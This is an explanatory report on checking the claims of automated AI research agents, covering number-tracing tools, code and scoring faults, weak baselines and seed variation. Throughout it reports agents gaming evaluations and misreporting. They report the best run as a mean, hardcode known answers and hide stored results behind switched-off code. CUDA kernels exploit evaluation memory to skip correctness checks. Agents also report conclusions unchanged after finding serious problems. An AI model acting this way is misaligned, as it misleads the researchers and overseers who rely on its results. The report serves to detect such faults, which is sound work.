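*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system of the same name that keeps a registry of values measured in its experiment runs. The registry holds the mean, the standard deviation and the individual seed scores for each condition. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it, and it receives ready-made tables of registered values to put in the paper. A program then compares every number in the draft with the registry entries for the relevant condition. If it can't match a number in the abstract or the results, it rejects the draft.

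Liu and colleagues tested the verification by switching it off and having the system write papers on the same ten topics. The number of papers that scored high enough for acceptance rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record. The average quality score barely changed, from 5.62 to 5.48 out of 10, so it did not reveal the unsupported values. AI reviewers' scores were similarly insensitive when Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong numbers in a paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of those numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

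A registry can only confirm that a measurement took place. In one of AutoResearchClaw's papers, eight methods of testing a model all measured a bias of exactly zero. The experiment had collapsed, but the zeros were real measurements, so they passed the registry's check.

*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed rules to the finished report and its logs. If a table row names a log file, for example, every number in the row must appear in that file, and a mean and its standard deviation must appear on the same logged line. Yang and colleagues tested the rules, together with some automatic checks of the code, on 16 small research projects. Together they blocked five of the seven defective projects, but one of these only by luck, because they flagged some harmless unit conversions and missed the wrong total in the report. They also missed a calculation that divided by the wrong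 sample size, because the log contained the same wrong answer as the report. They blocked two of the nine sound projects, one of them because its report described a score as 1.4598 points "below" another and the log contained −1.4598. Yang and colleagues had these projects in view while they finished the rules, so the results may be worse on other projects.

Numbers that the agent calculates while writing, such as an average that no program ever saved, are hard to trace with any kind of lookup. PaperAnchor handles these by having the agent write a "recipe" for each number, a few lines of code that compute it from the raw data. Software reruns the recipe as soon as the agent edits the paper, and the result must round to the printed number. The recipe must read data files that existed before the writing began and have not changed since, so the agent can't create a file to support its claim.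 The recipe also may not contain the printed number or do its own rounding.

Nguyen and Bagci tested this on a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers. People recomputed 122 of them by hand and found 16 errors. Rerunning the recipes caught 14 of the 16, while looking up stored values caught three. The recipes also raised some false alarms, failing for 24 of the 193 numbers that two AI auditors had both judged correct. In both missed errors, the recipe computed a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. In one case, the recipe counted 14 data series, but the sentence referred to 12 distinct ones, since two of the 14 were variants of others. The software doesn't compare the recipe with the sentence, so someone still has to read both.

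Whether the check runs automatically also matters. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had an agent revise them. An average of 3.08 errors per paper survived with no check, and 2.96 survived when the agent could run the check as a command. When the software ran the check after every edit and told the agent what was wrong, no errors survived, even after the researchers told the agent not to weaken the paper's headline results. They planted errors only in numbers that already had a working recipe, which is the easiest case. Still, a report that mentions a verification tool should include a log showing that the tool ran.

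Google Research's *Science One Framework* extends tracing from numbers to the sentences around them. A verifier compares each claim with the source the agent declared for it. If a claim goes further than its source, the system rewrites it more cautiously instead of deleting it.

All these methods rely on the result files being genuine. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which describes another tool for checking papers against their code, assumes that the agent may have altered both the paper and the code. PaperAnchor's ban on new data files is a partial defence because it covers only the writing stage. An agent that controls the experiments could write a false result to a log before then, and the number in the paper would still match the log.

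### Tracing the 72.1%

The invented report in the opening section claims that a gating module "raises accuracy from 71.0% to 72.1% (mean of three seeds)". Suppose the reader opens the result files and finds three runs with the gate, scoring 72.12%, 71.58% and 71.40%. Their mean is 71.70%, so the agent has reported the best run as the mean. The 71.0% comes from a single run of the original code.

A search for 72.1 would have matched the first run, so it would not have flagged the number. AutoResearchClaw's registry might well have accepted it too, because the registry stores individual seed scores alongside the means, and 72.1 is a seed score from the right condition. *VeriLoop*'s rule about means would not have applied, since the sentence gives no standard deviation.

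Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker would get it right or wrong depending on what the agent had saved. Without small words and figures, the claim has eight words: adding, gating, module, raises, accuracy, mean, three, seeds. Suppose the best run's label consists of "gating", "seed" and "accuracy". It shares two words with the claim ("seed" and "seeds" don't match exactly), and the two sets together contain nine different words. The score is 2 / (√9 × √8), or 0.24, which is well above the threshold.

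Now suppose the agent also saved a summary file with the true mean, under the words "gating", "summary", "mean" and "accuracy". One of the ten decoys for 72.1, 71.7, matches this entry. Three words overlap and the total is again nine, so the decoy scores 3 / (√9 × √8), or 0.35. This is higher than the reported number's score, so p rises to 0.18 and the checker withholds its certificate. Without the summary file, and if no decoy closely matched another entry, the checker would certify the 72.1% by mistake.

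With PaperAnchor, a recipe that averaged the three files would return 71.70, which does not round to 72.1, and the agent would see the correct value immediately. A recipe that used only the best run would pass, but anyone who compared it with the words "mean of three seeds" could spot the problem.

A single report is often quicker to check by hand. The reader needs the three result files behind the 72.1% and the file behind the 71.0%. Here the corrected gain is 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.1, and it compares the mean of three gated runs with one run of the plain model.

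## Checking the code for bugs and evaluation errors that look like gains

A number can match the result files and still measure the wrong thing. In the invented report, the reader found three gated runs that average 71.70% and one plain run at 71.0%. That 0.7-point difference is no evidence that the gate helps if the code never applies it, or if the program that computes accuracy counts some wrong answers as right.

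Four kinds of fault are worth looking for, and each tends to leave signs.

| Fault | Signs in the code | Signs in the logs and results |
|---|---|---|
| The method was never implemented | A function that nothing calls, or an answer typed into the program | A run too short for the work described, no saved model, or predictions identical to the baseline's |
| A setting never varied | A loop that ignores its own variable | The same value logged for every run, or scores that hardly differ |
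| Test data leaked into training | A loader that reads every file, or data scaling computed before the split | More training examples than the split should leave, or test accuracy as high as training accuracy |
| The scoring code is faulty | A check that accepts missing or unchanged output | Gains larger than the data or hardware allow, or many answers marked unreadable |

### Code that differs from the description

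Two early tests of The AI Scientist found several of these signs. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the original version, running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, a small film-recommendation program and asked for research on saving energy. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors it couldn't fix. These failures did little harm because a crashed experiment produces no score to report.

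An experiment that ran to the end was more misleading. It concerned cross-validation, a way of estimating a model's accuracy by splitting the data into k parts and training k times, each time holding out a different part. The proposed variant, "e-fold", saves energy by using fewer parts. The system planned to try e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2 throughout. It also never re-ran the ordinary method for comparison, and its results made e-fold look better. Beel and colleagues point out that e-fold by design can't perform better than the full procedure. The edit history was also a warning sign, because the coding assistant added 818 characters to the program in the first round and changed nothing in the next four.

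Another manuscript claimed that its algorithm was energy-efficient, but training time fell only from 116 seconds to 115, and memory use rose. The manuscript also cited better prediction accuracy as evidence, although accuracy does not measure energy use.

Papoyan, a student at the same university, repeated the exercise with the same language model and dataset. Papoyan's *AI Scientist in Practice* reports that three of eight experiments failed and that later rounds of editing changed at most 0.3% of the code. None of the five finished manuscripts included a statistical test of its gains. The failure rate of 38% (95% confidence interval 9% to 76%) is close to the 42% (15% to 72%) in the earlier exercise, but both samples are tiny.

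The second version of The AI Scientist writes its own experiment code and repairs crashed experiments, but Lu and colleagues list wrong implementations of the main idea among its common failures.

Newer agents have the same problem. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks drawn from published science, and had an AI judge inspect everything each run produced. In 577 of 800 runs (72%), the judge found that the code differed from the method in the report. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, 85% of the judge's findings matched theirs, but Fei and colleagues do not give the judge's accuracy for this fault alone. Most of the tasks were open scientific questions, so the 72% is not a failure rate for claims of improvement. It may also reflect a broad definition of the fault, since most long projects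 depart from the described method in some way.

In one of these runs, the agent had to train a model on solved examples of an equation and predict the solutions of new ones. The task's documentation gave the exact solution, sin(πx), and the agent submitted that formula without opening the training data. Its error was close to zero, and anyone who re-ran the program would get the same score.

Another agent had to search for the arrangement of a quantum error-correcting code that produced the fewest errors. It wrote a real search function but put it behind a switch that was off by default. With the switch off, the program returned a stored answer. The agent disclosed this in the code comments, but a reader who only checked that a search function existed would have missed it. It is more useful to check which lines the scored run executed.

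Software can catch some of this. Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) asked agents to beat the published scores of 48 machine learning projects in *DeltaML-Bench* and audited every run. One program scans the code for fixed return values, numbers equal to the reported score, words such as "dummy" and "fake", and error handlers that return a preset score when the real computation fails. Another looks for signs of real training, including a saved model of plausible size, a log that covers enough data, a falling training error and recent file dates. A language model then reads the record of the whole run.

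The audit flagged about 46 of 96 twelve-hour runs by Claude Sonnet 4 in a standard agent framework, and 9 of 96 by GPT-5, both 2025 models. Only 23% of those Claude runs recorded an improvement, about half as many as were flagged. Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often the audit is wrong, and the only framework with no flagged runs was their own. Someone therefore still needs to read the code, whether or not the audit flags a run.

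A reader can test the gating module without training anything by loading the trained model, forcing every gate shut and scoring the model again. Accuracy should drop sharply because no signal gets through. If it stays at 71.7%, the network is bypassing the gate.

### Test data in the training set

A model that has trained on a test example can often recall the answer, so even a small leak can produce a gain of ordinary size. Suppose the gated model is really no better than the plain one and gets 71.0% of unseen images right, but a share f of the test images slipped into its training data and it gets all of those right. Its measured accuracy is

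71.0 × (1 − f) + 100 × f = 71.0 + 29 × f

Accuracy reaches 71.7% if f, the leaked fraction of the test set, is 0.7 / 29, or 2.4%. In a test set of 10,000 images, about 240 leaked images would account for the entire gain.

The leak creates a false gain only if it affects the new version more than the baseline. If both versions trained on the same 240 images, both scores rise and most of the effect cancels. The dangerous edits are therefore those that change the data, such as adding training images or changing how the program splits the files, and an agent may describe such an edit as a minor clean-up.

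Leaks can also be indirect. A program may compute the average brightness of all images before the split and use it to adjust the training images, or choose input features by how well they predict the labels in the full dataset. The second leak is much worse because it uses the test labels to design the model.

A reader can find exact copies by computing a hash of every training and test file and looking for matches. Finding cropped or resized copies requires a similarity search. The reader can then remove any matching images from the test set and rescore the existing models without retraining them. If the gain disappears, it was probably due to the leak.

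There is little evidence on how often agents leak data. Luo and colleagues found no sign of it in two older systems. *Into the Unknown* flagged 23 papers, but for a broader fault that includes choosing between versions by their test scores. Fei and colleagues counted leakage together with other ways of fitting an answer to the grader, so their counts don't separate it either.

### Faults in the scoring code

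In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that rewrites kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics chip. A rewritten kernel must give the same output as the original in less time. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times over PyTorch, the standard machine learning library, and a median speedup of 1.34 times across 250 tasks.

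Outside analysts could not verify the speedups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) mentions a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels and pointed to a fault in the scoring. The Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a correction that Sakana had issued by 24 February. The company said its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had in some cases avoided the correctness check.

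Sakana had used tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark, and later accounts of that benchmark explain how this kind of fault works. The scoring program first runs a trusted version of the operation, which leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory. It then runs the new kernel and reads its output. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that do nothing, so the scoring program reads the old answer from reused memory, marks it correct, and records almost no running time. If the trusted version takes 2 milliseconds and the empty kernel takes 0.02, the log shows a 100-fold speedup.

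One such result can distort a mean. If nine kernels are 1.2 times as fast as the original and the tenth appears to be 100 times as fast, the mean speedup is 11.1 and the median is 1.2. Sakana's median was therefore less sensitive to the fault than its record figures, although a median is also misleading if enough of the kernels are invalid.

A later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), measured the problem in new runs. An improved agent optimized 200 KernelBench tasks with an average speedup of 3.13 times, but the average fell to 1.49 times when tasks with known flaws were excluded. Some invalid kernels had passed the benchmark's checks with apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times. The agent still appears to have found faster code, but most of the apparent gain came from flawed tasks.

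A scoring program can also accept wrong answers because its tests are too easy. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two examples from KernelBench, which tests kernels on random inputs. One task computes the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive shares adding up to 1. The mean of those shares is always 1/n, so a kernel that ignores its input and writes 1/n passes, however many random inputs are tested. Another task subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with zero. If the inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the right answer is always zero, so a kernel that only writes zeros also passes every test.

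Fei and colleagues' judge found that agents used circular validation or similar shortcuts in 69% of runs, including experiments set up so that the method could not fail.

Lange and colleagues' replacement benchmark varies the inputs and starting values and measures running time in several ways. They also trained AI reviewers to spot incorrect kernels before running them. The reviewers were 73% to 82% accurate on small sets in which half the kernels were wrong. That accuracy is useful for discarding bad candidates early but far too low to certify a result.

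Reported speedups can be checked against the limits of the hardware, which do not depend on the scoring code. Suppose an operation must read one gigabyte and write another, and the chip can move 2,000 gigabytes per second. The operation then takes at least 1 millisecond. If the original implementation takes 3 milliseconds, no kernel that does the full job can be more than three times as fast, so a reported speedup of 100 times is an error even if every test passes.

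Sakana had published about 30,000 of the agent's kernels as a "verified" dataset. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used these kernels for comparison but did not rely on the label. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

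### Errors that repeat with every run

Rerunning an experiment does not expose a fault that affects every run in the same way. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) gives an example from the development of Munin, an assistant that answers questions from a research group's collection of papers. Munin is not a research agent, but the same kind of fault can occur in any automated evaluation.

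Fischer and colleagues tested whether a model's answers were better supported when it chose what to read than when it received the top five search results. A small judge model compared each claim in an answer with the passages the system had retrieved. The step that collected those passages used a list of retrieval tools that was older than two of the system's reading stages, so the judge saw only a fraction of what the model had read and marked well-supported claims as unsupported.

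Across two models and three runs, the measured benefit was practically nothing, between 0.010 and 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. These three results were consistent but all wrong, and after the developers completed the list, the measured benefit was 0.258 for one model and 0.336 for the other.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If T is the true difference, B the error due to the fault and eᵢ the random variation in run i, then each run measures

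dᵢ = T + B + eᵢ

Averaging more runs shrinks the random part but leaves B untouched. For the first model, T was 0.258 and B about −0.24 every time.

The fault in Munin's case hid a real gain, but B can just as easily be positive. Suppose leaked images add 0.7 points to every gated run. The three gated scores have a standard deviation of about 0.375 points, so the uncertainty in their mean is 0.375 / √3, or 0.22 points. A hundred runs would reduce that uncertainty to 0.04 points and make the false gain look more convincing.

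A second fault in Munin made the step that reorders search results compare scores on different scales, which cut a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.469 to 0.117. A controlled comparison on a public benchmark revealed the fault. If an agent had used the faulty version as its baseline, almost any replacement would have looked like a large improvement.

### The order of the checks

The agent's own notes are a sensible place to start. In 660 of Fei and colleagues' 800 runs, the agent identified a serious problem while reviewing its work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. Searching the notes for such admissions takes minutes and may settle whether a reported gain is real.

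The reader should then compare the code with the description of the claimed change, phrase by phrase. For the gating report, the reader would find the lines that create the gate, apply it, set the three seeds and select the test images. The log should show that the reported runs executed those lines with those values. The reader should do this before checking the scoring program, because even a correct scoring program will score the wrong model if the code doesn't match the description.

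Next, the reader tests the scoring program on inputs for which the correct output is known. The program should return an accuracy of 100% when the predictions are the true labels. When every prediction is the same class, it should return that class's share of the test set, which is 10% with ten equally common classes. It should report an error when given an empty file.

Running a published method with a known score is another good way to test the code. When Munin's search component scored 0.479 against a required 0.5, Fischer and colleagues ran an older, well-studied search method through the same program. It scored 0.652, close to the published 0.665, so the program was probably sound and the component weak.

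Tests of a scoring program must use inputs in the same format as the new version's output. Munin's scoring program worked for two models that wrote "Answer: A" in plain text, but it missed some correct answers that a third model put in bold. Tests on the first two models' output would not have revealed this. The missed answers, together with a fault in how the third model called its tools, lowered that model's measured accuracy from 56.3% to 46.7%, a difference of 19 questions out of 199.

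Someone should recompute the score from the saved predictions with independent code. Fischer and colleagues compared their own ranking measures with a standard library and got identical results. The second program should take the labels from the original dataset, not from the agent's copy, or it may repeat an error in that copy. Having the same agent write the second program is risky for the same reason. Claude Fable 5's completeness check in *Into the Unknown* missed four runs because the agent had derived the check from the faulty launch program.

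Rescoring the gating claim takes four files of predictions, one for each gated run and one for the plain model. If the agent saved only the final percentages, the reader has to regenerate the predictions from the trained models. If those models are also missing, someone has to repeat the training.

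## Checking that the baseline is strong enough

A weak baseline inflates a reported gain just as an overstated result does. In the invented report, the agent claimed a 0.7-point gain after making 40 attempts at the gated model and running the plain one once, so the plain model is more likely to have unfixed mistakes and untried improvements. The agent may also have chosen an old or easily beaten baseline, broken it while rebuilding it, left it at default settings, or given it less training or computation.

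### Broken reproductions

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to have AI agents turn a machine learning idea into a paper. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and judged the experiments, and Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three of the four attempts failed.

One of the failures concerned world models, which are networks that learn to predict what happens next in an environment. The baseline was Dreamer, an established world model. The coding agent rewrote Dreamer for a different software library and mistakenly replaced the real rewards with zeros. The part of Dreamer that estimates future rewards therefore had nothing to learn from, and the baseline scored 95% below established results. The agent tested its hypothesis anyway and reported success because the new method matched the baseline. A separate evaluation agent later judged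 the comparison invalid.

If the original Dreamer's established score is 100, this baseline scored 5. A new method that scored 10 would have doubled the baseline's score but still been 90% below the original Dreamer's.

In another attempt, also on world models, the test environment was so easy that the new method and the baseline both avoided almost every failure, so the experiment could not have shown a gain. A third attempt, on cooperation between agents, never got past the coding stage. The fourth found that a proposed way of detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training did worse than simpler measures, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the resulting paper. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often baselines break.

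Researchers can check a baseline by running it and comparing its score with the published one. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 scientific benchmarks before letting agents try to improve on the baselines. They included a task only if their own run of the published model matched its published score within a set tolerance. For three benchmarks, they had to add a training program that the original release lacked.

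The allowed gap between the baseline's published score and the agent's reproduction has to be small compared with the claimed gain. If the plain image classifier scores 71.5% in its original paper and 71.0% when the agent runs it, the 0.5-point shortfall could account for most of the 0.7-point gain. If a baseline has no published score on the agent's data, it can be checked on a public dataset where it has one.

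Baseline figures from some agents also deserve more suspicion than those from others. Lee and colleagues found misreported baseline results in 12 of 45 papers by three open-weight models, but in only 3 of 90 papers by the other six agents.

### Default settings against a tuned method

A fair comparison would give the plain classifier the same 40 attempts as the gated one, with the same rule for choosing the winner. Zhong and colleagues tested how much improvement such tuning can explain. They first let Claude Opus 4.6 improve results on six of their benchmarks by any method, using eight GPUs for 12 hours. Then they gave it the same resources but allowed it to change only existing settings, such as the learning rate.

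| Benchmark | Baseline in the original paper | Gain with any change | Gain from tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | Tuned | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | Fixed settings | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | Fixed settings | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Tuned | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Tuned | 45.9% | 4.3% |
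| PFDelta (power grids) | Tuned | 47.9% | 4.6% |

The gains are relative to the baseline, and those in the third column are averages of four runs. On the two benchmarks with fixed settings, tuning alone recovered 44% and 47% of the agent's gain. On the last three, whose baselines had already been through a systematic search, it recovered only 9% to 12%. ATAT's gain is too small for the comparison to mean much. Five benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a good part of an agent's gain over an untuned baseline may come from tuning that nobody had done. Half of the 20 published baselines had fixed settings.

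Ordinary tuning sometimes does as well as the agent. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) gave a version of Karpathy's loop and a classical tuning program 50 trials each on four datasets. It reports that the tuning program matched or beat the loop on three of them, though the loop ran only once per dataset. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) also found classical methods ahead when both sides could change only a fixed list of settings, but its agents ran on small language models.

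Stronger agents with more freedom do better against classical tuning. In *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), research systems tried to make a small language model more efficient in nine different ways, with up to 100 experiments for each. A classical tuning method ranked last, behind six systems running on Claude Opus 5. One task was to shrink the model without making its predictions much worse. Tuning alone cut it from 50.3 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 26.4 million, and a simple agent loop cut it to 15.2 million. The agent's model is 43% smaller than the tuned version, which is a better measure of what the agent added than the 70% reduction from the original.

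A report may lack a tuned baseline because someone told the agent not to produce one. Zhong and colleagues wrote extra instructions that raised Opus 4.6's average gain from 10.4% to 20.1%. The instructions forbade the agent to tune the baseline in its first round of experiments or to run it with several seeds. This is sensible if the goal is a high score, but the reader then lacks the comparison needed to support an improvement claim.

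### Extra training and computation

In one case, Opus 4.6 cut the error on a forest-carbon benchmark by 14.7%. Its winning entry averaged the predictions of 14 models and took about 49 hours on one chip, compared with 4.5 hours for the baseline. Averaging several models usually improves predictions whatever their design, so a fairer baseline would average about ten copies of the original model. The extra computation wasn't essential, because with the added instructions the agent found a different design that cut the error by 35.3% in under six hours.

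Models can also differ in how much computation they need to make predictions. On three image benchmarks, entries produced with the added instructions took more than ten times as long as the baseline to make a prediction. A hospital or a phone maker might reject a model this slow even if its accuracy gain is real.

The size of a gain can depend on what the comparison holds equal. Chen and colleagues combined discoveries from their searches into a new training program and compared it with the original. After both had trained on the same amount of text, the new program's training loss (a measure of prediction error) was 2.544 and the original's was 2.675, a gain of 0.131. But the new program used more computation for each piece of text. With equal computation, the original trained on more text and reached 2.617, which reduced the gain to 0.073. About 44% of the 0.131 gain had come from the extra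 computation.

Karpathy's loop trains every run for five minutes, so a change that only makes the program run faster will improve the score, because the model sees more text. The speedup is real, but a report could easily credit the improvement to a better design. A claim about speed needs a comparison at equal wall-clock time on the same hardware, and a claim about a better design also needs one at equal computation. If the gate makes each pass through the images 10% slower, the plain classifier should get 110 passes for every 100 that the gated one gets.

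Agents given equal time can still make unequal numbers of attempts. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested whether agents do better when they keep what they learned from earlier tasks, giving them 30 minutes for each new task. The benefit shrank for all five agents, including ones running on Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when the comparison matched the number of candidate solutions. After a further correction for the score of the first working solution, it was negative for all five. Experience gave the agents a faster or better start but did not make them better at improving a solution afterwards. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that a more elaborate research system may likewise win a comparison only because it makes more attempts.

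### Old and easy competitors

A writer who compares a method with several baselines can choose which one to emphasize. The research system in *JANUS* (2026) beat the weakest human baseline on 100% of its tasks but beat all the human baselines on only 43.3%. Both figures are accurate, but only the second supports a claim of improvement over the best available method.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents strong baselines to beat. They took five papers that had won distinctions at leading conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring program and the earlier methods that the paper had beaten. To check the set-up, they put the removed methods back and got close to the published scores.

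An agent running on GPT-5 tried each task three times and beat the strongest available baseline in one of the 15 runs (6.7%, 95% confidence interval 0.2% to 32%). In that run, the task was to explain a model's predictions about time series, and the agent scored 31% above the baseline on one measure but 8% below it on the other. Garikaparthi and colleagues report the average, a gain of 11.5%.

Their results also show that a run can look like a success even when it scores below the baseline. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run reached 94% of the withheld method's score, but the baseline given to the agent already reached 99%.

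Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, running in their developers' own coding tools, did not beat the baseline on any of the five ResearchGym tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues list no newer models on their leaderboard, but the results of Zhong and colleagues suggest that newer models would do much better. Opus 4.6 beat the best published result on 18 of their 20 benchmarks, with a median gain of 5.6%, and on every benchmark, at least one of four agents beat the best published result. However, those agents also had far more computing power than the single chip in ResearchGym.

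Even the best published result can be easy to beat. On one of the Mars tasks, Opus 4.6 raised a standard object detection score from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing RetinaNet, the detector in the published baseline, with Faster R-CNN. Trying a few other standard methods on the same data would have exposed the weak baseline, but checking that it was recent would not have, because Faster R-CNN is older than RetinaNet.

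### Trivial alternatives

A trivial alternative is a method that takes almost no thought, such as choosing at random. Comparing against one shows how much of a gain anyone would have got. *DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used one to test whether agents can pick good training data. In one task, agents had four hours to choose 50 recorded conversations for teaching a small language model to use software tools. They could inspect the data and run the model, but not train it or see the test.

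The model scored 31.67% before training and 36.53% after training on the conversations that the best agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ranked highest. Training on 50 conversations chosen at random raised the score to 34.75%, so 3.08 of the agent's 4.86-point gain (63%) required no skill in selection. Comparing the agent's result only with the untrained model would therefore overstate its skill. The six agents beat random choice by only 0.35 to 1.78 points. In a second task, on using a computer's command line, ten agents ranged from 0.55 points below random choice to 0.99 above it.

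The random baseline also has a weakness, because Zhang and colleagues drew only one random set for each task. They tested the resulting model several times, which shows how much test scores vary for that model but not how a model built from another random set would have scored. An unlucky draw of the random set for the tool-use task could explain the agents' small lead.

Trivial alternatives also help in judging the research system itself. ShinkaEvolve, developed at Sakana AI, keeps a collection of programs and repeatedly asks language models to modify the promising ones. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared it with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per method for each problem. Plain sampling asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also shows the model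 some earlier programs that ran, picked at random regardless of score.

Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. When each method could write 50 programs for each of ten optimization problems, both simple methods won on eight. In ten machine learning competitions, plain sampling matched or beat a specialized system called AIDE in only two, while sequential sampling did so in six. Gideoni and Risi have both worked at Sakana, so rivalry probably doesn't explain the results.

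Gideoni and colleagues gave all methods the same prompt, because hints can matter as much as the search method. In packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its developers' published result in all three runs with their expert hints, but in only one of three without them. A baseline without the hints would have looked worse for reasons unrelated to its search method.

These experiments used Gemini 2.5 models, which are now old, but Chen and colleagues found something similar with Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. A loop that changes one program at a time and keeps what works came second overall with both models. The system that came first was more complex, and it was a different one for each model.

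### When a tuned baseline costs too much

Developers can reply that tuning a baseline properly may take more computation than the discovery did. If the plain classifier has six settings with five possible values each, trying every combination takes 5⁶, or 15,625, training runs. The agent found its gated model in 40 runs. Even modest comparisons can take considerable money or time. Gideoni and colleagues spent more than $70 per problem to run ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods, so they ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem. In *DataSense-Bench*, using DeepSeek V4 Pro to choose tool-use data cost less than a dollar, but training and testing a model on each set took about 3.6 hours.

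The reply is right about exhaustive tuning, but a fair comparison only requires equal effort. Forty runs of the plain classifier would roughly double the project's compute, and they would support the claim that the gated model is better when both get 40 runs.

A smaller budget can also be informative, especially if the claim is false. The reader can try the most promising settings for the plain model first and stop as soon as it reliably reaches 71.7%, which might take only two or three tries. If ten tries don't close the gap, the reader can conclude only that ten rounds of tuning failed to match the gated model, not that no plain model would. Because of the selection effect, the reader should repeat the best setting with new seeds before relying on it.

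Shorter training runs also save money, but the claim then covers only short training, since a method that learns quickly at first may lose its lead later. If there is no budget for tuning, the agent can still run the baseline exactly as published, confirm that it reaches its published score, and claim an improvement over that configuration. That may be enough for a team already using that configuration to decide whether to switch, but the team still wouldn't know whether the gate caused the improvement or whether a few hours of tuning the baseline would have done just as well.

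## Repeating runs to see whether the gain exceeds random variation

The invented report's corrected gain is 0.7 points. Even if the code is correct and the baseline well tuned, two runs of the same program could easily differ by that much. The reader needs to know how much scores vary when only the seed changes, and whether that variation could explain the gain. Repeating runs can't expose a bug that shifts every score equally, so this check comes after the code review.

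### Where the variation comes from

Small early differences between seeds can grow as training goes on. Repeating a run with the same seed does not measure this variation. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares a network with memory to one without, six runs repeated with their original seeds produced exactly the same weights. Such a repeat can confirm that a logged run is genuine, but it does not add an independent score. Exact repetition is often impractical on GPUs, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to plan for the variation instead.

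Scoring can also add noise. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a language model answered the same 200 maths problems twice, with no training in between and at a setting that should always produce the same answer. The verdict changed on 16 problems when the server handled 64 requests at once, and on four when it handled one at a time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times in each of 12 set-ups on a benchmark of 500 software problems. Within a set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

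If most of the variation comes from scoring, scoring the same trained model several times can average it out with little compute. In *Memory or a Clock?*, however, scoring accounted for only 16% of the variance between seeds for one network and 37% for the other. The rest came from training, and only more training runs can average it out. An image classifier usually gives the same answers to a fixed test set every time, so nearly all its variation between seeds comes from training.

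Many papers report error bars that account only for the number of test questions, and these can be much too narrow. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek and tested them on 1,000 questions. The margin of error from the choice of questions was about ±3.4 points, but three training runs that differed only in random seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written.

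### How many runs a gain needs

The usual measure of seed noise is the standard deviation, s, which is roughly how far a typical run falls from the average. Suppose ten runs of the plain classifier give s = 0.6 points, and the gated classifier varies by about as much. The three gated runs have a standard deviation of only 0.37 points, but three runs are too few to estimate it reliably, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.2 to 2.4 points.

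If each version has n runs, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

s × √(2/n)

The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both means. With one run of each program, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 × √2, or 0.85 points. If the agent's original gap of 1.1 points had come from one run of each, it would be about 1.3 standard errors. Two runs of the same program would differ by at least 1.1 points about one time in five.

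The corrected comparison is even weaker. It has three gated runs and one plain run, so the standard error is 0.6 × √(1/3 + 1), or 0.69 points, and the 0.7-point gap is only about one standard error. Two identical programs would differ by at least this much nearly a third of the time.

To detect a true gain of d, each side needs approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

The 1.96 is the threshold, in standard errors, that the measured difference between two identical systems would exceed only 5% of the time. The 0.84 increases the number of runs so that a true gain of d would produce a measured difference above that threshold 80% of the time.

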